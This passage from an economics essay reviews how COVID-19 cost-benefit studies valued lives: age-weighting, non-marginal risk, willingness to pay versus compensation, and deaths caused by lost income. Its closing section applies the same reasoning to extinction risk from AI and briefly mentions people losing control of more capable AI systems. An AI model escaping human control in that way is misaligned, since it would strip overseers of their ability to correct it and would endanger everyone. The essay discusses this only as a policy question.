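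These calculations assume that every year of life is equally good. Saving a 40-year-old adds 40.7 years on average and saving a 75-year-old adds 12.3, so a utilitarian values saving the younger person 3.3 times as highly. Taking the square root of total years lived, which gives priority to the worse off, makes the gains √80.7 − √40 = 2.66 and √87.3 − √75 = 0.68, a ratio of 3.9. A logarithm favours the worse off more strongly and gives a ratio of 4.6. Counting years of life therefore accounts for most of the difference between the two ages, and the extra priority for the young accounts for the rest.

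All of these ratios are above the roughly 2.3 at which Thunström and colleagues' distancing breaks even, but distancing could still pass Adler's test. The break-even ratio counts every dollar of lost output equally, whereas a social welfare function gives more weight to a dollar lost by a poor household than by a rich one. Distancing would look worse if the $7.2 trillion came mostly from waiters and shop assistants, but less so if the government taxed people with secure incomes to replace those workers' wages. The poor were also more likely to catch the virus, so some of the lives saved would count for more than their ages suggest. Applying Adler's approach would require much more detailed data on who lost income and who was at risk than the early studies had.

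## Valuing a reduction in risk that is not small

Multiplying any value per death by the number of deaths assumes that people keep paying for safety at the same rate however much of it they buy. If someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, this implies that they would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 risk, which is more than most households could afford. According to *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, a typical policy lowers each person's risk by about 1 in 10,000, one hundredth of the larger reduction.

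Zingales's figure of 7.2 million deaths brought this objection into the public debate. Econlib's *End the Lockdowns Now* is by an economist who had always taught the VSL with examples in which a policy saved a few lives, and who realised on reading Zingales that it "breaks down when we're talking about a million lives". Strictly, the problem is the size of each person's risk rather than the total number of deaths. A million deaths among 328 million Americans is a risk of 1 in 328 each, but among the world's eight billion people it would be 1 in 8,000, which is about the size of risk that wage studies deal with.

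*The Value of Life and Hedonic Damages* (Frankel and Linke, 1991) explains where the straight line comes from. Economists can safely add up the extra pay many workers accept for small extra risks to find how much the group values the loss of one member. Scaling up one worker's sum to the value of his whole life is much less safe, because nobody has observed how he would behave if death were certain. The pandemic estimates fall somewhere between these two cases, because they add up small sums over many people, but each person's risk is well outside the range the evidence covers.

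Economists disagreed on whether a VSL derived from small risks overstates or understates the value of reducing a large one. Broughel and Kotrous thought the size of the risk might be a reason to lower the VSL. *The Benefits and Costs of Social Distancing in Rich and Poor Countries* (2020) concluded that its VSL-based estimates probably understated the losses in countries with older populations. The direction of the error depends on whether people pay to remove a risk or receive money to bear one. For a large risk, they would pay less than a straight-line extrapolation from small risks implies, but would require more in compensation.

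### Why the rate falls

In the standard model, as Hammitt shows, buying safety lowers the VSL in two ways.

The risk effect arises because people who die mostly don't miss the money they spent. Someone who will probably die soon therefore gives up little by spending, which economists call the dead-anyway effect. As survival becomes more likely, the person is more likely to miss each dollar, so they pay less for the next reduction in risk. This effect is tiny for healthy people because the VSL falls at most in proportion to the rise in the chance of survival. Raising that chance from 99 to 100 percent lowers the VSL by no more than 1 percent.

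The wealth effect is much larger. Every payment leaves the person poorer, and poorer people pay less for safety. With an income elasticity of 1, someone who has spent half their wealth will pay half as much as before for the same reduction in risk.

### A rule for one year's consumption

Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, asked what share of one year's consumption everyone would give up to avoid the deaths from an uncontrolled epidemic. Let c be a person's yearly consumption, u(c) the utility of a year lived at that level, and u′(c) the utility of one more dollar. If the virus kills a share δ of the population and each victim loses LE years, the average person loses δ × LE × u(c). Giving up a share α of consumption costs about α × c × u′(c). Setting the two equal gives

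α ≈ δ × v × LE, where v = u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c))

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The three economists took it from the EPA's VSL. Dividing $7.4 million by 40 remaining years gives $185,000, about six times US consumption per person in 2006. With a death rate of 0.81 percent and 14.5 years lost per victim,

α ≈ 0.0081 × 6 × 14.5 = 70.5%

This treats the last dollar given up as no more painful than the first. To allow for diminishing marginal utility, Hall and colleagues used the curve u(c) = ū − 1/c, where ū is a constant. On this curve, a person whose consumption has halved feels the loss of another dollar four times as much. The cost of giving up a share a of consumption, in the same units as before, is then 1/(1 − a) − 1 instead of a. Setting that equal to 0.705 gives

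a = 1 − 1/(1 + 0.705) = 41%

In this model, two million deaths are still exactly twice as bad as one million. The rate falls only because each further cut in consumption is more painful than the last.

Hall and colleagues also tried a death rate of 0.44 percent, based on an Indiana study that tested people for past infection. At that rate, the straight-line answer is 38 percent and the corrected one is 28 percent. The correction is smaller at this rate because people give up less. Correcting also makes the result less sensitive to the value of life. At the higher death rate, raising v from 5 to 7 moves the straight-line answer from 59 to 82 percent, but the corrected one only from 37 to 45 percent.

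The 41 percent depends on two doubtful inputs, the death rate and the shape of the utility curve. A death rate of 0.81 percent means 2.7 million American deaths, but Ferguson and colleagues projected 2.2 million, for which the rule gives 37 percent. A gentler, logarithmic utility curve gives 51 percent, and a curve on which losing a dollar hurts eight times as much once consumption has halved gives 36 percent.

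### How fast people have to pay

Americans were consuming $14.7 trillion a year at the end of 2019, so 41 percent is $6.1 trillion. Greenstone and Nigam's earlier estimate was higher, at $7.9 trillion, although it covers a million fewer deaths. Hall and colleagues' figure is lower because they account for diminishing marginal utility, without which they would have reached $10.4 trillion. They attribute Zingales's $65 trillion to his much larger number of deaths and the many years of remaining life he implicitly assumed for each victim. They also point out that Thunström and colleagues' flat $10 million per death amounts to assuming that every victim had 40 years left.

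Correcting for the size of the risk reduction would reverse Thunström and colleagues' finding that distancing was worth its cost, even if $10 million were the right value for every life, regardless of age. Their $12.4 trillion benefit is 84 percent of a year's consumption. Putting 0.84 into the corrected formula lowers the benefit to 46 percent of a year's consumption, or $6.7 trillion, slightly less than the $7.2 trillion cost.

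But this assumes that people pay the whole sum in one year, and Thunström and colleagues spread their cost over 30 years. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that a country could spread the loss over time by cutting investment as well as consumption, which would give a value between the straight line and their corrected figure. If people paid in equal parts over ten years, the same formula (ignoring growth and interest) would value the distancing at $11.4 trillion, and it would comfortably pass the cost-benefit test. A payment worth most of a year's consumption is therefore close to marginal if people can spread it over a decade, though not if it is due at once.

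Córdoba, Ripoll and Yang (2020), in *The Full Recession*, object to the utility curve itself. When v is 5, the curve that Hall and colleagues use values a year of life at five times consumption for an average person, but at only twice their own consumption for someone who consumes half as much, and at nothing for someone who consumes a sixth as much. That is hard to believe. The curve also implies, with v at 6, that the VSL rises by about 2.2 percent for each 1 percent increase in income, while most studies find 1 percent or less.

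Córdoba and colleagues' model avoids this and still reaches an average of 41 percent. The agreement is partly luck, because they count 1.9 million deaths, for which Hall and colleagues' rule would give about 34 percent. The share also varies widely with age. The average 25-year-old would give up 5 percent of a year's consumption, a 45-year-old 23 percent and a 60-year-old 80 percent. The median voter, aged 46, would also give up 23 percent. A government choosing for everyone would give up between 11 and 73 percent, depending on how much it dislikes inequality.

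They also estimate that if the cost lingered for about eight years, as after the 2008 financial crisis, people would on average accept a loss of 31 percent in the first year. If it lasted for 30 years or more, they would accept 12 percent. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) similarly estimate that people would be willing to pay 10 percent or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics.

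### Hammitt's formula

Hammitt follows a single person who buys safety in tiny steps. At each step the person pays the VSL that fits their remaining wealth and current chance of survival. When the income elasticity is 1 and money is worth nothing after death, adding up the steps gives

wealth left = w₀ ÷ (1 + δ/s₀)^(s₀V₀/w₀)

where w₀ is wealth at the start, s₀ the chance of surviving the year, V₀ the starting VSL and δ the reduction in risk. Hammitt set w₀ at $60,000 (the median US household's income), s₀ at 0.99 and V₀ at $10 million, which makes the exponent 165. For a reduction of 1 in 100, the bottom of the fraction is 1.0101 to the power of 165, or 5.25. The person is left with $11,400 and has paid $48,600.

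| Reduction in risk | Straight line | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 3 | Elasticity 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $992 | $976 | $925 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,210 | $8,040 | $5,810 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $48,600 | $31,100 | $15,900 |

Surveys mostly find an income elasticity below 1, and reviews of wage studies put it between 0.5 and 1. Studies that follow one population over time find higher elasticities, of 1.5 to 2 for American workers between 1940 and 1980 and 3 for the Chinese city of Chengdu between 2005 and 2016. No study that Hammitt cites finds an elasticity near 10.

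With an elasticity of 1, the straight line is only about 9 percent too high for a reduction of 1 in 1,000, although the payment is already 15 percent of the person's wealth. The error becomes serious only when the payment is a much larger share of wealth, as it is for the average risk of about 1 in 150 in Ferguson and colleagues' uncontrolled scenario. Under the formula, a person would pay $40,200 to remove that risk at an elasticity of 1 and $26,500 at an elasticity of 3, compared with $66,700 on the straight line. The size of the reduction alone would therefore cut the average value per death from $10 million to between $4 million and $6 million, about as much as a constant VSLY does.

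Hammitt adds that the pandemic as a whole may be non-marginal while particular decisions, such as whether to open schools, are marginal. An analyst could then use the ordinary VSL for each decision, but adding up the results would bring the error back. For example, in Hall and colleagues' figures, people would give up 23 percent of a year's consumption to prevent only the deaths of victims under 65. By the same formula, they would give up 29 percent to prevent only the deaths of older victims. To prevent both, they would give up 41 percent, less than the 52 percent total of the separate answers.

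### Would anyone pay $48,600?

Hammitt himself doubts that a household would pay $48,600 to avoid a 1 in 100 risk of death. American households with about $60,000 of income spend $54,000 a year, including $18,600 on housing and $7,200 on food. After paying $48,600, such a household would have about $11,400 left, which would not cover its housing. The calculation also compares one person's risk with a whole household's income, which makes the payment look more affordable than it is. Hammitt doesn't mention this. A couple who both faced a 1 in 100 risk would have to make two such payments out of the same $60,000.

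One of his two explanations is that people divide their money into mental accounts and resist moving it between them. A household that sets aside a fifth of its income for health and safety will not pay more than that for any reduction in risk, however large. Its willingness to pay then falls much faster than ordinary estimates of the income elasticity suggest. The last column of the table roughly illustrates this, with a payment of about a quarter of wealth for a reduction of 1 in 100.

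The other explanation is that the model is right, and people would spend nearly everything they have to remove a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. Hammitt cites research that attributes more than 60 percent of US personal bankruptcies to medical spending. He also describes a survey in which people imagined they had a fatal disease and chose between treatments with different chances of cure and of avoiding bankruptcy. On average, they valued an increase in the chance of cure five times as much as an equal increase in the chance of avoiding bankruptcy.

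This evidence mostly concerns people who are very ill, or who imagine they are, and the dead-anyway effect makes such people willing to pay more. In Hammitt's model, someone with a 50 percent chance of surviving the year has a VSL of nearly $20 million and would pay $57,700 to improve that chance by 1 in 100. For a healthy 40-year-old in March 2020, whose risk of dying was much lower, $48,600 looks more like an upper limit than a best estimate.

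### When the rate changes the policy

Thunström and her four co-authors later dropped the constant VSL in *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* (Newbold, Ashworth and colleagues, 2023). They point out that a constant VSL implies paying nearly one and a half times average income to remove a risk of 1 in 100. If the rate of payment falls as the risk reduction grows, a person would pay 76 percent of a year's income on a logarithmic utility curve, or 49 percent on a steeper one.

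The team then looked for the distancing policy with the largest net benefit, first with a constant VSL and then with one that falls along the logarithmic curve. Without controls, 0.894 percent of the population would die.

| | Constant VSL | Falling VSL |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the contact rate | 62% | 34% |
| Length of distancing | 334 days | 141 days |
| Share of population that dies | 0.023% | 0.687% |
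| Benefit, as a share of yearly GDP | 121% | 25% |
| Cost, as a share of yearly GDP | 76% | 15% |
| Net benefit, as a share of yearly GDP | 45% | 10% |

With a constant VSL, the best policy suppresses the virus for most of a year and prevents nearly all the deaths, whereas with a falling VSL it lasts less than five months and prevents only 23 percent of them. On the logarithmic curve, the long suppression would cost 76 percent of GDP but be worth only about 70 percent. The choice between mitigation and suppression, the two strategies that Ferguson and colleagues had set out, therefore depends on an assumption about how much people mind losing income.

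Newbold and colleagues take the whole payment out of the first year's income, while about 60 percent of the cost of suppression comes during the recovery that follows. If people could spread their payments in the same way, suppression would look better than it does in their analysis. They also find that frequent testing, with isolation of those who test positive, beats distancing whether the VSL is constant or falling, because far fewer people have to stay at home.

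### Payment and compensation

Hammitt's table covers only reductions in risk, but his formula also works for increases. For an added risk of 1 in 100, δ is −0.01 and the denominator becomes 0.9899 to the power of 165, or 0.187. Dividing $60,000 by 0.187 gives about $320,000, the wealth the person would need to be as well off as before. The compensation is the difference between the two amounts, about $260,000.

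| Change in risk | Payment to remove it | Straight line | Compensation to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $992 | $1,000 | $1,008 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,210 | $10,000 | $10,900 |
| 1 in 100 | $48,600 | $100,000 | $260,000 |

For small risks, it hardly matters whether an analyst asks what people would pay to avoid the risk or what compensation they would need to accept it. At 1 in 100, the compensation is more than five times the payment. Its exact size is uncertain because it depends on how a person with $60,000 would value safety after becoming five times as rich. If the value of safety rises with wealth at an elasticity of 0.5, the compensation falls to about $143,000. At an elasticity of 3, no amount of money would be enough for an added risk above about 1 in 330.

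In his blog post *The Non-Linear Loophole?*, Bryan Caplan, whose thought experiment Allen used, agrees that someone who would accept a 1 percent chance of death for $100,000 need not accept certain death for $10 million. But he argues that the straight line still roughly holds for low risks, so its failure at high ones does not justify the spending on COVID-19. Under the formula, the line does roughly hold at a risk of 1 in 1,000, where it is less than a tenth too low, but the 1 percent in his own example is already too large a risk, at least for someone with a median income.

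The gap between what people would pay to stop a risk and what they would accept to allow it matters most when one group imposes the risk on another. Suppose a project is expected to kill 10,000 people, which costs $100 billion at the usual VSL. If it exposes 100 million people to a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, they would pay $99 billion in total to stop it or accept $101 billion to allow it. If it exposes one million people to a risk of 1 in 100 each, they would pay only $49 billion to stop it but would want $260 billion to allow it. Concentrating the danger on fewer people therefore makes the project look less harmful when the harm is measured by what they would pay, but much more harmful when it is measured by the compensation they would want.

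Valuing a risk reduction by what people would pay for it assumes that those in danger must buy their safety from whoever endangers them. Few people would accept this if a factory owner created the danger, and it would be odd to defend a large imposed risk because the victims could not afford to remove it. The pandemic was less clear-cut. Nobody had chosen to expose the country to the virus, so it made sense to ask what people would pay for protection. But a shop assistant whose employer reopened early could reasonably ask how much she should be paid for the added danger.

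Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, suggests that when some people gain and others lose, analysts should ask directly whether the benefits to some justify the harms to others, rather than hide that question in a technical debate over whether to measure willingness to pay or willingness to accept compensation. This is good advice for large imposed risks, where the choice of measure can determine the result before anyone has discussed who bears the risk.

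The philosopher John Broome goes further and rejects both measures. In *Trying to value a life*, he argued that no sum compensates a person for certain death, and that analysts had illegitimately avoided this problem by pricing the risk of death, which people will accept for a finite amount. Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, adds that a risk of 1 in 10,000 is exactly one ten-thousandth as bad as death, and that compensation rises faster than the risk only because money is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it.

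*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about courts and the end of the world, also holds that a life is worth the same no matter how likely it is to be lost. It concludes that people who demand compensation out of proportion to the risk are irrational. Broome's explanation is better, since the standard theory of rational choice predicts that people will demand such compensation.

If Broome is right, the $260,000 overstates how bad the added risk is, but it still measures how much compensation people would need to agree to the risk. The rest of society might be able to pay that compensation to a small group. If the risk falls on everyone, nobody else is left to pay, and a risk of 1 in 100 would pass a compensation test only if the project that caused it also made people about five times as rich.

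## Counting the cost: lost output and its effects on health and on the VSL

The cost of social distancing is everything people give up because of it, measured against the same baseline as the deaths it prevents. That includes wages and profits, but also a term of school, a visit to a dying parent and the freedom to leave the house. The analyses of 2020 mostly counted lost GDP, because it was already in dollars and forecasters published new estimates every few weeks.

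### What lost GDP measures and what it misses

Even estimates of lost GDP depend on the baseline. World output fell by 3.5 percent in 2020, but the Brookings Institution (2021) put the loss at 7 percent because, before the pandemic, forecasters had expected output to grow by 3.4 percent. Thunström and colleagues similarly calculated their $7.2 trillion as the difference between forecast paths for GDP with and without distancing.

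That figure covers all distancing. For the cost of lockdown orders alone, Broughel and Kotrous used the economist Anna Scherbina's estimate that suppression cost $35.8 billion a week more than mitigation, or about $5.1 billion a day and $465 billion a quarter. Mulligan estimated that shutting down all non-essential activity cost nearly four times as much, $1,768 billion a quarter, but he compared the shutdown with normal life before the pandemic.

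Broughel and Kotrous then had to decide how many days of the orders to count. In their June 2020 working paper, they weighted each state's orders by its share of GDP. On average, stay-at-home orders and business closures were both in force for 50 days, and at least one of them was in force for 91, which gave a cost of between $255 billion and $464 billion. They got the 91-day figure by assuming that any order still in force in late May would last until 4 August. They used fewer days in the published version.

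The daily rate may also be too low for this purpose. Broughel and Kotrous use $5.1 billion as the cost of going from no orders to strict ones. But Scherbina's mitigation scenario already includes bans on large gatherings and rules that keep workers apart, so the figure covers only the move from mild orders to strict ones.

GDP is an imperfect measure of cost. Lost output can overstate the harm because, as Broughel and Kotrous note, a family that cooks at home instead of eating out loses less than the restaurant's takings. It can also understate the harm because statisticians measure government services largely by what they cost to provide, as Fernández-Villaverde and Jones (2020) explain in *Macroeconomic Outcomes and COVID-19*. A closed school whose teachers still draw their salaries therefore counts as if it were open. In the second quarter of 2020, US GDP fell by 9.1 percent while real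 government consumption rose by 0.6 percent.

Lost schooling is therefore almost invisible in the GDP figures for 2020, and shows up only decades later if the pupils earn less. Broughel and Kotrous value the lifetime production of a child aged 5 to 17 at about $1.28 million. If closures lowered that by 1 percent for some 50 million schoolchildren, the loss would be about $640 billion, more than their highest estimate of the orders' cost, $464 billion. The 1 percent is an assumption. The Cato Institute (2023) reports that elementary pupils in Sweden, which kept its schools open, suffered no learning loss. This is consistent with closures having caused the losses elsewhere, but doesn't show how large those losses were.

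The best later estimate of the mental health cost is the Institute for Progress's $2.3 trillion to $6.3 trillion. It covers harm from the whole pandemic, including grief and fear of infection, and no one can reliably say how much of it came from distancing, let alone from lockdown orders.

Lost liberty is even harder to price, because there is no market for it. Caplan's thought experiment, in which people give up some of their life to avoid restrictions, allows a break-even calculation. At Robinson and colleagues' $455,484 per year of life, one day for each of 328 million Americans is worth about $410 billion. Thunström and colleagues' net benefit of $5.2 trillion would therefore disappear if the average person would have given up 13 days to avoid the distancing. The break-even number is higher if the days come off the end of life, since analysts discount later years. Caplan's guess of two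 months would imply a cost of about $25 trillion, more than a year's US output. That is only a guess, but 13 days is not an outlandish answer, and an analysis that values lost liberty at zero also assumes an answer. Adding the mental health figure to this estimate would double-count some of the harm, because distress is one of the reasons people would give up the days.

### Countries that lost lives and output together

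Fernández-Villaverde and Jones did not find that countries with fewer deaths lost more GDP in the first half of 2020. Distancing would have produced that pattern if it simply traded output for lives.

| Country | COVID-19 deaths per million by 9 October 2020 | Output lost in the first half of 2020, as a share of a year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | More than 600 | 6% |
| Sweden | About 575 | About 2% |
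| Germany | About 115 | Slightly over 2% |
| Norway | About 50 | About 2% |

The United Kingdom did badly on both deaths and the economy, while Norway did well on both. American states varied just as much. New York and California each had the equivalent of an extra 5 percentage points of unemployment for a year, but New York had about 1,700 deaths per million and California about 400.

Fernández-Villaverde and Jones explain this with two opposing forces. All else equal, closing more of the economy reduces output and saves lives. But masks, better ventilation, protection of nursing homes or luck can lower deaths at little cost, and people who feel safe go back to work and to the shops. Timing also matters, because a country that stays open, suffers a wave of deaths and then shuts down anyway loses both lives and output. The United Kingdom seems to have followed roughly this path.

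An analyst can't attribute all the lost GDP to lockdown orders. Sweden, with few orders, lost about as much output as Norway did with many, but Norwegians also had much less virus to fear, so comparing the two countries doesn't isolate the effect of the orders. Goolsbee and Syverson's border comparison is better evidence that people stayed at home mostly by choice. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones cite a study by Arnon, Ricco and Smetters, which also attributes most of the fall in US employment to voluntary behavior but finds that government measures cut deaths by 30 percent in the first three months. If both findings are right, the orders caused a small part of the economic damage and prevented a substantial number of deaths, which would support the case for them.

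Some evidence does point to a trade-off. One group of researchers compared Nordic regions and estimated that Sweden's lighter approach prevented between 9,000 and 32,000 spells of unemployment or furlough per million people by late May. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones set the top of that range against Norway's lower death rate and get a crude ratio of 61 jobs per life. The bottom of the range gives about 17. Researchers who found no correlation between lockdowns and excess deaths in Europe write in spiked's *How Sweden proved the world wrong about lockdown* (2024) that GDP fell further where lockdowns were stricter. Some of that fall was probably due to the virus, since badly hit countries also tended to lock down harder.

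Later data also undermined the early comparison with Norway. Persson, Geoffard and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of behaviour, health, and GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in Europe*, counted deaths from all causes in the European Economic Area from 2020 to 2022. Sweden had the lowest excess mortality of any country in the area, although its rules were the least strict for much of that time. Data up to October 2020 alone would have suggested nearly the opposite conclusion about Sweden. Across countries, they found no significant link between stricter rules and fewer excess deaths, but they state that national averages can't establish cause and effect.

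### Deaths caused by lost income

Opponents of lockdowns often argued that recessions also cause deaths, an idea older than the pandemic. People spend part of their income on reducing their risk of death, so a policy that makes them poorer raises their risk of dying from something else. A costly enough safety measure could therefore cause more deaths than it prevents.

Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, calculate how large a loss it takes to cause one death:

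income loss per death = VSL ÷ share of each extra dollar that goes on health

People who choose sensibly will keep spending on health until preventing one more expected death costs them the VSL. A cut in health spending equal to one VSL therefore causes about one death. But people who lose a dollar of income cut their health spending by only about ten cents, so a total income loss of roughly ten times the VSL causes one death.

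Broughel and Viscusi got the ten cents by multiplying the share of income that Americans spend on health, between 10.9 and 17.8 percent, by 0.7, the percentage by which health spending changes when income changes by 1 percent. That gives 7.6 to 12.5 cents. With a VSL of $9.4 million, a loss of $75 million to $123 million leads to one death. The updated version, *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi 2021), gives a range of $83.1 million to $133.8 million, with a midpoint of $108.5 million.

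| Loss of income | Deaths at $133.8 million each | Deaths at $108.5 million each | Deaths at $83.1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 7,500 | 9,200 | 12,000 |
| $7.2 trillion (Thunström and colleagues) | 54,000 | 66,000 | 87,000 |

Even 87,000 deaths is 7 percent of the 1.24 million that Thunström and colleagues expected distancing to prevent. Broughel and Kotrous ran the same check on Zingales's $65 trillion, using a similar figure of $111 million per death, and got 590,000 deaths. That is far below the 7.2 million lives Zingales hoped to save and the 30 million deaths his critic on Econlib predicted. Broughel and Kotrous add that the method may not hold for a loss as large as three years of GDP.

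Older studies implied a much higher toll. They compared the death rates of richer and poorer people directly and estimated one death for every $8 million to $26 million of lost income in the United States, or between 38,000 and 125,000 deaths per $1 trillion. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because illness also makes people poor, and education improves both income and health. The $8 million figure is also hard to believe. If it were right, a safety measure that cost the usual VSL of about $10 million per life saved would kill more people than it saved, and people who buy safety at that price would be making themselves less safe.

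Broughel and Viscusi avoid confusing cause and effect by assuming how lost income affects mortality instead of observing it. They assume that the last dollar of health spending saves lives at the rate the VSL implies. Much medical spending may save fewer lives than that, but they also leave out the lives saved by safer cars and better housing. The number of deaths also depends on who loses the money, which an average doesn't show. One study they review found that the loss needed to cause one death is about twice as large among the richest fifth of Americans as among the poorest fifth, and most of the waiters and shop assistants who lost work in 2020 were not rich.

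An analyst who subtracts both the lost income and the deaths it causes counts the same harm twice. When a million households lose $108.50 each, about a tenth of the $108.5 million total is safety they can no longer buy, so the loss already includes the $10 million value of the extra death. The calculation is useful for judging whether a policy saves lives on balance. It counts against the claim that lockdowns must have killed more people through poverty than they saved from the virus. But that claim becomes plausible if the orders prevented only 4,000 to 16,000 US deaths, as Herby and colleagues estimate, because a loss of $0.4 trillion to $1.7 trillion would be enough to cancel the gain.

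There seems to be no good estimate of whether the 2020 recession had this effect, and earlier recessions are a poor guide. Persson and colleagues describe a well-known 2000 paper by Christopher Ruhm, which found that health improves in recessions, perhaps because people drive, smoke and drink less. Others disputed the finding, and Ruhm reported in 2015 that the pattern no longer appeared in recent data. Studies of sudden gains in income also conflict. One study of Swedish lottery players found that winners were less likely to die, while another found no effect on adult mortality. American retirees who received higher pensions because of a quirk in the law died at higher rates than those who received less.

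The 2020 recession also differed from others in two relevant ways. Governments replaced much of the income that people lost, which should have prevented some of these deaths. But hospitals and clinics put off ordinary care for months, which could cause deaths even among patients who lost no money. Broughel and Viscusi also expect lost income to harm health slowly, mainly through mental health and the circumstances of young children. If they are right, most of the deaths would come too late to be counted in excess mortality for 2020 to 2022.

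### How lost income changes the VSL

Poorer people pay less for safety, so a recession should also lower the value of preventing each death. Hammitt cites evidence of this from China, where the VSL estimated from wages was substantially lower when unemployment was high. He argues that in a pandemic the size of the effect depends mainly on how long the loss lasts, and uses a two-period model to show why.

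Let c₁ be a person's consumption this year and c₂ their yearly consumption afterwards. They survive this year with probability s and can then expect t more years. Their VSL is

VSL = (u(c₁) + t × u(c₂)) ÷ (s × u′(c₁))

where u is the utility of a year's consumption and u′ the utility of one more dollar. The top of the fraction is what the person loses by dying now, and most of it lies in the future. A bad year lowers u(c₁) but leaves the other t years alone, whereas a lasting loss lowers every year.

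The denominator complicates this. A person who can't borrow is short of money this year whether the loss is temporary or permanent, so each dollar spent on safety hurts more in either case. Hammitt responds that governments borrowed on people's behalf in 2020 and supported their consumption, which spreads the cost over many later years.

An example shows how much the borrowing matters. Suppose someone expects 40 more years after this one, values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, and has a logarithmic utility curve, on which losing a dollar hurts twice as much once consumption has halved. With no interest, a 10 percent loss has these effects:

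| Loss | Fall in the VSL |
|---|---|
| One year's loss, spread by borrowing over all 41 years | 0.3% |
| One year's loss, with no borrowing | 10.0% |
| The same loss every year for life | 11.6% |

A temporary loss therefore lowers the VSL very little if someone can spread it over time by borrowing. Without borrowing, it lowers the VSL nearly as much as a permanent loss does, at least on this curve. Hammitt's conclusion holds for the United States in 2020 mostly because the federal government ran a deficit.

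The correction is small for the early cost-benefit analyses. In Thunström and colleagues' forecasts, GDP with distancing stays about 2.5 percent below its old path indefinitely. On the same assumptions, a lasting loss of that size lowers the VSL by 2.9 percent, which takes about $0.4 trillion off the $12.4 trillion benefit. Fear of the disease could easily raise the VSL by more than that. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, a survey in Taiwan found a VSL of $3 million to $12 million, compared with $1.5 million to $2.2 million two years earlier for deaths from lung disease and lung cancer, though panic may account for some of the difference.

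Pretnar (2020), in *The Intergenerational Welfare Implications of Disease Contagion*, reaches the much gloomier conclusion that economic restrictions do more harm than good as long as COVID-19 deaths in the United States stay below 750,000 in 2020. In his model, people choose how much to invest in their health, and that determines both their life expectancy and their VSL at each age. A pandemic recession lowers incomes and also makes health care less effective, as when hospitals postpone operations. Young people lose most in the long run because they have the most years ahead of them. For a disease that killed the young, like the influenza of 1918, he finds that even a deep recession would be worth it.

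Pretnar is right that an analysis should count postponed care and harm to children, but his measure of welfare is flawed because it treats a fall in people's VSL as a loss of welfare. Even a small fall becomes a very large loss when summed over a whole population. If everyone's VSL falls by 1 percent, from $10 million to $9.9 million, the total loss for 328 million Americans is $33 trillion, over four times the value of 750,000 deaths at $10 million each.

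But the VSL is a rate of exchange between money and risk, and it can fall a long way without anyone being much worse off. The person in the example above who has one bad year and can't borrow loses a tenth of a year's consumption, but their VSL falls by almost 25 years' consumption, mainly because dollars have become scarcer for them. Counting that fall as the harm exaggerates the harm by a factor of more than 200. Pretnar's model also allows for changes in life expectancy, which are real losses, so his result isn't all exaggeration. Still, the 750,000 threshold seems much too high.

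### Leaving the price of a life to the reader

Some economists preferred not to combine deaths and dollars in a single total. Fu, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *The Great Lockdown and the Big Stimulus*, plot each policy as a point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the share of the population that dies of the virus, and the vertical axis shows the average economic loss among the living, measured as the one-off payment, in months of income, that would compensate for it. The points for lockdowns of different lengths form a curve they call the pandemic possibility frontier.

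To draw it, they combined an SIR-type epidemic with a model of US households that differ in income, savings and occupation. People in the model stay away from shops and workplaces as deaths rise, even without orders. With no lockdown and no government aid, the average loss is around two months' income. A two-month lockdown without aid raises it to just over three months' income, so about two-thirds of the economic harm would have happened without a lockdown. That share is much smaller in Thunström and colleagues' main case, where the uncontrolled epidemic reduces output a little under half as much as distancing does.

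The frontier is steep in the middle and flatter at both ends. A short lockdown prevents many deaths for its cost because it keeps intensive care units from overflowing. A very long one can hold off a second wave until a vaccine arrives. A lockdown of medium length costs a lot and prevents few additional deaths, because it lasts longer than needed to protect hospitals but ends before a vaccine arrives. Fu and colleagues think this explains some of the public disagreement, because people who assumed different lengths of lockdown could disagree about the trade-off and each be right for the length they assumed.

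An advantage of this approach is that nobody needs a VSL to choose between two policies when one does better on both deaths and economic loss. In the model, the relief package of spring 2020 lowered the average economic loss by about 20 percent and left the number of deaths almost unchanged. Taxes on crowded forms of consumption and on-site work, with the revenue returned to the affected workers, would have led to the same number of deaths as a lockdown at a lower average cost.

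The graph also shows how the losses are distributed, which a single net-benefit figure does not. Under the two-month lockdown, people near the top of the range of losses lose more than twice as much as people near the bottom. Middle-income households lose the most, since the poorest depend more on government transfers and the richest can mostly work from home. The taxes would make the losses more unequal, so even a policy that is better on average leaves a dispute about compensation.

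The graph shows the trade-off, but choosing between two points on the frontier still requires putting a price on a life. Suppose a longer lockdown costs one more month's income, say $5,000 per person, and prevents deaths equal to 0.1 percent of the population. It then costs $5 million per death prevented, and a government that chooses it has decided that preventing a death is worth at least that much.

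The model itself also uses a VSL. Kaplan, Moll and Violante (2020) explain in slides on the same research that they set people's fear of the virus to match a VSL of $4 million to $10 million. A higher value would make people in the model more cautious, which would change both the deaths and the economic losses before any reader applied a price. The slides also list what the model leaves out, including deaths from other causes and differences in risk between age groups. A reader who values preventing a death at 30 more than preventing one at 85 can't tell from the graph which age groups a policy protects.

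## Applying the calculation to extinction risk from AI

Some researchers think AI could kill everyone, either because someone uses it to design a weapon such as an engineered virus, or because people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. In 2020, the Stanford economist Charles Jones and a co-author estimated that Americans would give up 41 percent of a year's consumption to avoid the deaths from COVID-19. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones compares the risk from AI with the pandemic. The United States in effect spent about 4 percent of GDP, through lost economic activity, on a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least that high, so Jones suggests that similar spending might be worthwhile.

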